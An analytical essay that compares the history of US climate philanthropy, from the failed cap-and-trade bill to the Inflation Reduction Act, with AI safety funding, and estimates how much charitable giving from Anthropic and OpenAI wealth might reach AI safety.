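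The main coalition behind the cap-and-trade bill, the United States Climate Action Partnership, worked closely with business. Democrats from states with fossil fuels usually opposed limits on carbon, so the bill needed Republican votes, and the coalition expected companies to deliver them, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). The House passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never took it up.

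The best-known explanation of the climate bill's failure is *Naming the Problem* (2013), by the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol. It compares the climate campaign with the campaign for health insurance reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. The health reformers had built coalitions well outside Washington, while the climate reformers had put their money into bargaining among insiders. When conservative groups rallied Tea Party activists against the climate bill, wavering senators heard from its opponents but from few of its supporters.

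Comparing two bills from the same Congress rules out causes that would have hurt both, such as the recession. But health reform offered insurance to millions of people, while a carbon cap raises energy prices now for benefits that come much later. *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (Legal Planet, 2013), an economist's reply, adds that people searched less for "global warming" in states where unemployment rose, and that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts don't vote for carbon limits. A larger grassroots campaign might not have changed those votes.

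The climate campaigner Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argued that global warming has a deadline, so a bill weak enough to pass might not do much good.

Defeat alone doesn't show that the funders made a bad bet. A campaign with a 20% chance of winning a national carbon cap will probably fail but may still be worth funding. The funders have less excuse for how little they published afterwards. *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) found only two public assessments of the big funders' climate work. One was an independent review of ClimateWorks that described the effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". It became public only because WikiLeaks released a board member's hacked emails.

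### Where the grants went after 2010

Nisbet, a communication researcher, built a database of 2,502 American climate and energy grants that 19 foundations made from 2011 to 2015, and sorted each grant by its main purpose.

| Purpose | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and organising | 151.5 | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25% |
| Climate policy and adaptation, often local | 91.4 | 16% |
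| Farming, land and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13% |
| Limiting coal, oil and gas | 69.4 | 12% |
| Public transport and clean vehicles | 21.0 | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy | 10.5 | 2% |
| **Total** | **556.7** | |

The foundations almost stopped funding the promotion of carbon pricing, the policy at the centre of the 2007 plan. Grants to promote a carbon tax or cap and trade came to about $740,000 over five years, or 0.1% of the total. More money went to cities, states, poorer communities and public campaigns, much as critics of the 2010 effort had urged.

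The change was smaller than it looks. Of the $23.3 million for organising people around climate, $10 million went from MacArthur to the Nature Conservancy, one of the largest environmental groups, and $8 million from Hewlett to a joint project of the major groups. Grants for reaching conservatives were $2 million, less than 0.4% of all grant money. Carbon capture received $1.3 million, although *Design to Win* had relied on it for more than a tenth of its targeted emissions cuts.

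Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the amounts listed for them total $230 million, or 41%. Giving was therefore probably less concentrated than before 2011. Nisbet chose the 19 foundations for their size and influence, and some records were missing, including Bloomberg's for three of the five years. The study is good evidence of what leading funders preferred, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

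### Beyond Coal and cheap gas

The Sierra Club was the largest recipient in Nisbet's data, with $48.9 million. Most of that came from Bloomberg and MacArthur for work against coal. In its Beyond Coal campaign, the club and local groups opposed coal plants and sued their owners. By 2017 Michael Bloomberg had spent an estimated $164 million on political and legal campaigns to shut coal plants.

Many plants did close, but fracking had made natural gas cheap and old coal plants were expensive to run, so some would have closed without any campaign. The campaign could still have been good value even if it sped up only a small share of the closures. Suppose a typical plant emits 2.6 million tonnes of CO2 a year and the gas plant that replaces it emits half as much. Bloomberg's $164 million would match an offset priced at $6 per tonne if it brought forward the closure of seven plants by three years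 each. Matching the estimate of $0.29 per tonne for the Clean Air Task Force would take more than 200 plants closing two years early. Methane leaks from gas wells would raise the number of plants needed in both cases.

Funders also supported conflicting approaches to gas. Hewlett and Bloomberg gave the Environmental Defense Fund $5.2 million to make drilling cleaner and safer, while Hewlett and three other foundations funded groups seeking to restrict or ban it.

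### Paris, the 2022 law and the reversal

In a later essay, Nisbet named the 2010 bill and the talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement as top priorities for climate funders (Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*). Nearly 200 governments negotiated the agreement, so it is hard to say what foundations contributed.

The agreement is also easy to ignore. By the end of September 2025, 64 countries had submitted their new targets and 129 hadn't. The United States has withdrawn twice under President Trump. The forum post *What AI governance can learn from climate* attributes this partly to the lack of any penalty for leaving, and contrasts the agreement with the ozone treaty, which included trade measures. Evard notes that Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged to cover the missing American payments to the UN climate body. That helps the UN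 staff keep working but doesn't reduce American emissions.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was climate funders' biggest success in the United States. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to years of organised work to build a coalition around the belief that the future would be low-carbon. Youth protesters and a president who had campaigned on climate also contributed, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them and the foundations. Only Democrats voted for the law, but its supporters hoped that its tax credits would bring jobs to Republican states, which would then defend the tax credits.

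That theory failed its first test in July 2025, when Congress cut most of the credits for wind, solar and electric cars, even though Republican states had benefited most from them. The companies with the most to lose often didn't fight for the credits. Credits for manufacturing and for steady power sources such as nuclear survived because the administration liked them. The government also made it harder for renewable projects to get permits and cancelled energy research projects, although Republican senators had protected the research budget in Trump's first term.

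Ackva and colleagues estimate that about half of American climate policy and funding survived, which is more than existed in early 2021. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Congress is now unlikely to repeal more. The administration can still weaken the rules through its agencies.

Ackva and colleagues blame funders for the law's weak defence. By their count, left-leaning and mainstream green groups received at least ten times as much as groups on the right. The criticism is fair, although Founders Pledge, which published it, funds the groups on the right. The history also supports the opposite view. The 2010 campaign courted Republicans and produced no law, while the 2022 campaign largely ignored them and about half of the policy it produced is still in place. A donor who had to choose between a partisan law and no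 law should probably have chosen the partisan law.

### Does AI safety need a mass movement?

AI safety has also had a quick policy reversal. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring AI developers to share information with the government, and Trump revoked it about 15 months later. By late 2025, the EU was also preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* treats both as insider victories that proved fragile, which is close to Skocpol's explanation for the climate bill's failure.

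Some writers think AI safety should copy the climate movement. Erik Hoel recommended activism in 2023, even without a complete plan for solving the problem. A climate campaigner makes a more careful case in *Notes from the other existential risk*, arguing that climate advocates relied for too long on graphs and fear and talked too little about people's daily lives. The campaigner cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI acting against its makers' intentions.

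Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, rejects the idea of a popular movement for AI safety. Leicht expects such a movement to take up causes such as bans on data centres, drop the concern about extinction and damage the field's reputation for expertise. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety in 2021, has a similar fear and points to the muddled argument over how much water data centres use.

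The November 2026 midterms offered some evidence for each side. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the elections through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The total covers both industries, so it doesn't show how much AI money achieved. Even so, the results suggest that an industry can spend heavily and still lose when voters are angry, as climate campaigners have long hoped.

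But the voters were angry mainly about data centres. The next Congress could restrict their construction and do nothing about dangerous models, as Leicht fears. Safety donors also deserved little credit for the anger, since few of them had funded a mass movement.

The climate bill is also a warning about relying on companies as allies. Its backers counted on business to win over Republicans, but companies won over too few. AI safety has closer ties to its industry. The researcher Daniel Filan, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, compared the field to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

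### Will AI become a party issue?

Climate funders disagreed about whether to avoid party politics or use it. After 2016 the investor Tom Steyer wanted "regime change" through elections, while Hewlett's Jonathan Pershing insisted on working with the right and centre. Both sides received foundation money. Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, told Gunther that campaigns against pipelines and fracking had polarised the debate, partly on purpose. Two climate funders later wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy about seven mistakes their field had made, and described climate as a "profitable wedge issue".

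American polarisation explains only part of what has happened on climate. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, and neither American party had much influence on that.

AI hasn't yet divided the American parties as climate has. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the backlash against AI super PACs came from both parties. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill together that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes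 three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The parties could still divide over AI quickly. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and Democrats may decide that opposing the industry wins votes. Good Ventures has also repeated one of climate funders' mistakes by ending its funding for many Republican-leaning think tanks.

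### Too much money behind one idea

The 2007 plan had the support of six foundations and many experts, but its main policy still failed. Skocpol's report on why it failed appeared three years later. AI safety relies even more on one funder, Coefficient Giving, and may not have three years to learn why a plan of its own failed.

Coefficient, however, funds several approaches, including technical research, policy work and biosecurity. Biosecurity resembles climate adaptation, which climate funders neglected for decades. Many climate advocates treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, and *Design to Win* left it out. Researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI now argue that society should prepare to live with advanced AI as well as try to control its development, because control gets harder as more companies learn to build it. Biosecurity is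 one way to prepare, since better defences against engineered viruses are useful whichever company builds the dangerous model.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that carbon pricing, though elegant, mostly stalled, while an untidy mix of efficiency standards, subsidies and research grants made progress. If AI policy develops the same way, donors should be wary of putting most of their money behind one ideal law.

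### State and regional groups

Climate funders got more lasting results in the states than in Congress. The Energy Foundation laid the groundwork for renewable-energy policies that 29 states adopted, according to Gunther, and changes in federal policy didn't cancel them. The McKnight Foundation gave $3.3 million to a network of more than 150 groups in the Midwest, and the Chorus Foundation made ten-year commitments to groups in Alaska, eastern Kentucky, Buffalo and Oakland.

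It seems sensible to give such groups steady money for salaries and rent, because a campaign in one state can take many years and a group that closes after a two-year grant loses its local contacts. But the evidence is thin. Gunther describes the Chorus commitments without comparing their results with those of shorter grants.

The state strategy is riskier for AI than for climate because the federal government is trying to override state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every such move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If a donor paid for campaigns in ten states, one federal law could undo the results of all ten. State groups would still help fight that law, since members of Congress pay attention to their constituents.

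### No cheap substitute and less time

The falling cost of clean technology has protected climate progress better than any law. But in AI, falling costs let more people build powerful systems. A company that gives up a dangerous model also can't replace it with a cheaper, safe one that does the same work.

The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a method so cheap, or so useful to customers, that companies would adopt it even if no law required it. Donors could fund research on such methods.

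AI safety funders have an advantage over climate funders because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people and companies emit greenhouse gases. The June draft named four of these AI companies, so one set of auditors could cover most of the problem. That advantage shrinks as more developers catch up.

The largest difference is how much time funders may have. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years, while the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away. Climate funders had twelve years between the failed bill and the Inflation Reduction Act. An AI safety movement that took as long to build might be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

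A short deadline also makes a temporary win more valuable. Biden's order lasted about 15 months. If the danger from AI were spread evenly over five years, a 15-month rule would cover a quarter of it, compared with less than 2% of a danger spread evenly over 80 years. But if most of the danger came in the fifth year, a rule that lapsed in the second would cover almost none of it.

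## Will fortunes made in AI close the gap?

Fortunes made in AI probably won't close the gap in the next few years, though they could narrow it a lot. Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have set aside or promised hundreds of billions of dollars for giving. If they gave away $37 billion a year, the low end of the best-known estimate, about 40% would have to go to AI safety to match the roughly $15 billion given to climate mitigation. Their announcements so far suggest a much smaller share, and many Anthropic shareholders can't sell most of their stock until spring 2027.

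### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50 the next day, and the price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The sums below use $87.64 unless another price is given.

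Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion, worth $112 billion at the listing price and $118 billion on 23 November. According to Anthropic's listing documents, the pledge is voluntary and revocable. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

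About half of the staff have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion, at a share price of $95. The total is worth about $70 billion at the later price. The average match is 2.3 to 1, so about two thirds of the pledged shares must have earned the higher rate. The new shares issued for the match dilute other shareholders' stakes. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that prospective investors saw this cost in the company's accounts before the listing.

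The newest pool is the Public Benefit Fund, which received 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could next add shares at $124.50 a share, a 42% rise from the current price. With those shares, the fund would double to about $148 billion. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not a charity, and Anthropic has given no timetable for spending the money.

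### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives

The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, so its funding doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. In May, Ransohoff (2026) valued the stake at $220 billion in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, which implies that OpenAI is worth about $850 billion. In October, Olson valued it at about $130 billion in Axios, which implies that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. The lower figure probably repeats an old valuation.

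The foundation pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. That is less than 0.5% of a $220 billion stake. The foundation hadn't published a list of recipients by November, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money has been distributed. Reich debated AI wealth with Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Coefficient helps fund the magazine. Berger suspects the foundation will eventually become a private foundation. American law would then require it to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, or $6.5 billion to $11 billion.

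### Ransohoff's estimate, input by input

Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, expects AI wealth to add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend. The calculation, which Ransohoff calls "napkin math", adds up three pools of money and assumes their owners want to give away 10% a year. The table compares those pools, in billions of dollars, with the later figures.

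| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 130–220 |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 90 | 118 |
| Anthropic staff, with the company's match | 60 | 70 |
| Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | 74 |
| **Total** | **370** | **392–482** |

Ransohoff estimated the co-founders' contribution by multiplying Anthropic's $900 billion valuation by a 13% stake and an 80% pledge. The stake was too high, since their 1.69 billion shares are only about 10% of the company, but Anthropic's value has since risen by about two thirds, which more than offsets the error. For staff, Ransohoff started from someone else's estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that up to $900 billion gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and Ransohoff picked a number near the bottom of that range. The estimate of the total pool was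 therefore, if anything, a little low.

The 10% payout is much more doubtful. Ransohoff calls it conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption". Reich objected that even the wealthy tend to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would reduce the $37 billion to between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion.

Reich's rate seems to be the share of their own wealth that rich people give away, while Ransohoff's is the share of money already inside charities that leaves them. The co-founders still own their shares, so Reich's rate suits them better. Ransohoff's higher rate should fit staff who put shares into donor-advised funds. If the co-founders give 1.5% a year, the OpenAI Foundation and the Public Benefit Fund 5%, and the staff's donor-advised funds 20%, the total is about $30 billion a year, nearly half of it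 from staff. If the OpenAI Foundation kept to $1 billion a year, the total would be about $20 billion.

To reach $100 billion, both companies would have to double in value and the payout would have to rise to 15%. (That gives $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down.) The payout could rise because donors who fear the arrival of powerful AI may want to spend before it comes. Reich also argued that people who expect abundance in ten years should see little sense in saving charitable money for it.

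Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more sceptical. Its author has heard similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's gifts, and expects this wave to be less transformative than people hope. According to Berger, an extra $40 billion a year would raise American charitable giving by less than 10% and roughly replace what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025.

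### How much would AI safety need?

Donors would have to give AI safety about $15 billion a year to match climate mitigation giving. AI safety funders already expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, so new money would have to supply the other $13.2 billion. That is 36% of $37 billion, compared with 40% if new money had to cover the full $15 billion. Matching only the $6 billion that foundations give to climate would take 11%, again after subtracting the $1.85 billion.

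The next table shows the ratio of climate mitigation giving to AI safety giving that would result if climate giving stays at $15 billion, today's AI safety funders keep giving $1.85 billion, and none of the new money goes to climate. The first three rows apply a payout rate to Ransohoff's $370 billion.

| New AI giving per year | 5% to AI safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.55 billion (1.5% payout) | 7.1 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
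| $18.5 billion (5% payout) | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| $37 billion (10% payout) | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| $100 billion | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Climate philanthropy is about 8 times as large as AI safety philanthropy today. With a 5% payout from AI fortunes and a tenth of that money going to AI safety, AI safety giving would double and the ratio would fall to about 4. AI safety giving would overtake climate giving only if donors gave quickly and directed a large share to AI safety, or if AI companies became far more valuable.

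Climate would probably get some of the money too. If each cause received 10% of $37 billion, climate's total funding would be 3.4 times AI safety's, and the gap between them would remain about $13 billion.

### What have the new donors said they will fund?

The Public Benefit Fund is unlikely to give much to independent AI safety groups. Anthropic says that research on AI safety and interpretability has both commercial value and public benefit, so that work stays inside the company. The fund is for things the company can't easily do itself, such as making large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is workers who lose out because of AI, and Anthropic has already committed $200 million to that subject. The founders may think similarly. According to Sataua, chief executive Dario Amodei set out the pledge in an essay that warned of extreme concentration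 of wealth.

Anthropic's other recent gifts also have little to do with preventing catastrophe. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to groups including a food bank and a winter shelter. Another $150 million pays for a fellowship that places young people in nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. The US Treasury secretary says at least one co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

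The OpenAI Foundation's plans suggest that between about 6% and 25% of its giving could go to AI safety. Manifund estimates that AI resilience, the programme that includes AI safety, will receive $250 million in 2026, a quarter of the $1 billion the foundation pledged. If the programme's four subjects received equal amounts, model safety would get about 6% of the total.

Anthropic's founders and staff are AI safety groups' best hope for new funding. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good and favours global health, animal welfare and AI safety. As students, Amodei and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, spent a car ride discussing which charities do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Berger expects "historically large increases" in giving for AI safety. Berger runs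 the field's largest funder and talks to many of these donors, so the forecast is informed but not disinterested.

But charities in the other favourite causes also expect money. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals' welfare, told Pollard to expect "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Coefficient raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expects much more money for this kind of work later. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) collects proposals for spending the money on vaccines, maternal health and other global health work. Africa Jobs Fund, in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa*, considers it plausible that a tenth of the money will go to sub-Saharan Africa. These are hopes and guesses by people who work on those causes, and they can't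 all be right.

None of the gifts described here is meant to cut emissions. Effective altruists usually favour other causes, since 80,000 Hours and others think climate change is less neglected. Employees could still give to climate charities, and if the company matched a gift at the higher rate, $10,000 of an employee's shares would bring the charity $40,000.

Suppose a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to AI safety and none of the Public Benefit Fund's does. If every pool paid out at the same rate and the total was $37 billion, Anthropic's founders and staff would have to give about 60% of their money to AI safety for giving to that cause to match giving to climate. Some of them might give that much, but the seven founders and 5,300 employees have varied interests and almost certainly won't do so as a group.

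### Why the money may arrive late

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction lasts up to 180 days, though it could end sooner once the company publishes its first-quarter results. The founders have to wait up to a year after the listing for most of their shares, but can sell or give away some after about 180 days. So 2027 will probably be a year of partial giving, and 2028 the first year that could show the full effect.

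The share price may also fall. Between the opening trade on 19 November and the close on 23 November, the value of the founders' pledge dropped by $32 billion, more than twice what the world gives to climate mitigation in a year. The three Anthropic pools together hold about 3 billion shares, three times as many as the company sold in its record listing. Selling 10% a year would mean selling about 300 million shares, which the market could probably absorb. Selling much faster might push the price down. A general crash in AI stocks would be worse for AI safety than for climate, because some of AI safety's existing funders also have much of their wealth in AI.

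Donors may then leave the money in donor-advised funds, where no law sets a date for paying it out. The firms that manage the accounts earn fees on what stays in them. Reich calls the funds "a scandal" and says wealth advisers are marketing them to newly rich Anthropic employees. Berger is less worried and thinks the funds pay out about 20% a year on average, more than private foundations do.

Both can be right, because the average doesn't show how payout rates differ between accounts. If half of the money sits in accounts that pay out 40% a year and half in accounts that pay out nothing, the average is 20%. Reich says the industry doesn't publish figures for individual funds. An article in Fortune (2026) calls for providers that push donors towards active giving, and argues that getting idle accounts to give could by itself free billions of dollars. Adam Nash expects young AI workers to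 give faster than earlier donors did, which is possible, but he runs a provider that works with Anthropic and profits from the accounts.

Rich people also tend to give more slowly than they say they will, the subject of Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Soskis still thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they believe the technology could bring both great danger and great benefits.

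More giving would also require more people to choose the grants. In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp urges donors with AI fortunes to help train them. Coefficient says AI safety already has too few grantmakers. If each new grantmaker directs $30 million a year, it would take more than 120 of them to direct an extra $3.7 billion a year, at least twice as many as the field is thought to have now.

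Reich observes that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring many staff, but can usually manage only two of these. Reich recommends giving through organisations such as Coefficient. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the biggest donors for preferring intermediaries to direct support. The AI safety field already depends on Coefficient for more than half of its money, so sending new money the same way would increase its funding without adding independent judgement. Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow advice from groups like Coefficient, so the new donors might make funding decisions less concentrated.

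### Can AI fortunes pay for criticism of AI companies?

Even without outside pressure, a donor whose wealth is in AI shares has a financial reason to prefer research that companies find useful over campaigns to restrict them. If a strict law cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the Anthropic shares meant for giving would lose about $26 billion in value, over seven times all the AI safety funding that Manifund had tracked by November. A charity waiting for some of that money would therefore have a financial reason not to support the law.

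In *always be closing*, McIntire sees talk of the new donors' generosity as part of a public relations campaign by AI companies. That may be true of the publicity but tell us little about the grants. Reich goes further, arguing that large-scale philanthropy uses private money to gain public influence, so citizens should scrutinise it even when the donor means well. Reich also thinks a donor's best projects should eventually go to a legislature that can accept or reject them.

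The founders can also give away nearly all their shares without losing their joint voting power. Under the company's rules, they together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each needs to keep only 2% of their original ordinary shares to share in that power. A separate trust limits their control because it can appoint most of the board. Even after giving away 80%, they would keep shares worth about $4 billion each on average. The OpenAI Foundation is in an even odder position, since it can appoint the board of the company whose risks some of its grants address.

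Berger defends the donors on broader grounds, arguing that a billionaire's gift is much like anyone else's, an attempt to improve the world according to the giver's own judgment. Governments and markets also neglect people who can't vote or pay, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine. This is a good answer to the charge that philanthropy is always a grab for power, but it's weaker for AI policy, where governments might regulate the giver's own company.

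Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so it does pay for advocacy that the rest of its industry may dislike. But the safeguards it supports may not be the ones that would cost it most, and it can stop paying whenever it likes. The Public Benefit Fund won't fill the gap, because Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics. This rule stops the company from buying influence through the fund, but it also prevents the shares from funding lobbying to restrain AI companies.

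Some funders have tried to separate themselves from the AI companies. Astralis refuses their money, and Coefficient has given away its shares in AI start-ups. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They haven't named the nonprofit. If it still holds the shares, it would gain from Anthropic's success, and outsiders can't tell whether that affects any grant.

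Selling the shares reduces a donor's conflict of interest more than giving them away does. Once a donor-advised fund has sold its Anthropic stock and diversified, its value no longer depends much on how Anthropic does. But the donor may still work there, have friends there and believe in what it does, and those ties can also influence grants.

Donors also face pressure from politicians. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and that a former official mocked a comment Amodei made in 2010 about comparing the deaths of adults and infants. Donors who want to avoid such attacks may choose food banks over controversial causes, which would leave less for all AI policy work.

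### What does this mean for a donor giving now?

Berger advises donors who already have money available to spend it faster, because the gaps that are cheapest to fill may have closed by the time the new money arrives. Coefficient is doing this itself.

Assuming logarithmic returns, if AI safety gained 10% of $37 billion, the field's yearly giving would triple and the next dollar would do a third as much good as it does today. If AI safety gained 10% of $5.6 billion, the next dollar would do 77% as much good as it does today. A donor who can give $100,000 either this winter or in 2029 therefore has a reason to give this winter, but the strength of that reason depends on numbers nobody knows yet.

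A gift now may also only make work happen sooner. Suppose an AI safety group wants $500,000 to hire a small team and would get the money from an Anthropic employee in autumn 2027 anyway. A donor who pays in January 2027 buys about nine months of the team's work, plus whatever the employee then does with the $500,000 instead. That can be valuable if the next year matters a lot, but it is less valuable than paying for something the new donors will never fund.

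Donors with no stake in AI should therefore look first at work that people with AI fortunes have reason to avoid, such as lobbying for rules that companies oppose, lawsuits against them, and research that might embarrass them. A gift of $50,000 to such a group could still matter in a year when the field receives billions. Donors should check that the group does good work, since making the industry uncomfortable doesn't prove that it does.

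Relying on the new money before it arrives would be a mistake. FTX's promised money vanished quickly in 2022, after groups had planned around it, and the makers of the largest Anthropic promise can withdraw it. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is preparing sensibly. It raised investment for a supply of mobile phones, which recipients need for the transfers and can use even if the new money never comes. An AI safety group could similarly train a second manager or write down how it chooses projects. One donor could pay for either, and neither commits the group to salaries it can't afford later.

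Anyone who already has money in a donor-advised fund can start giving now. Reich suggests that these donors commit to paying out 10% or 20% a year, and give to an established charity such as GiveDirectly if they are unsure where to donate.

The prospect of AI money gives climate donors no similar reason to hurry or wait. Total climate giving is unlikely to change much, so a climate dollar should do about as much good in two years as today, apart from the emissions that the delay allows. Someone who plans to give equally to both causes could reasonably give to AI safety first. But someone who gives only to climate because they expect AI donors to fund AI safety fully is relying on founders who can still withdraw their pledge and staff who may prefer other causes.
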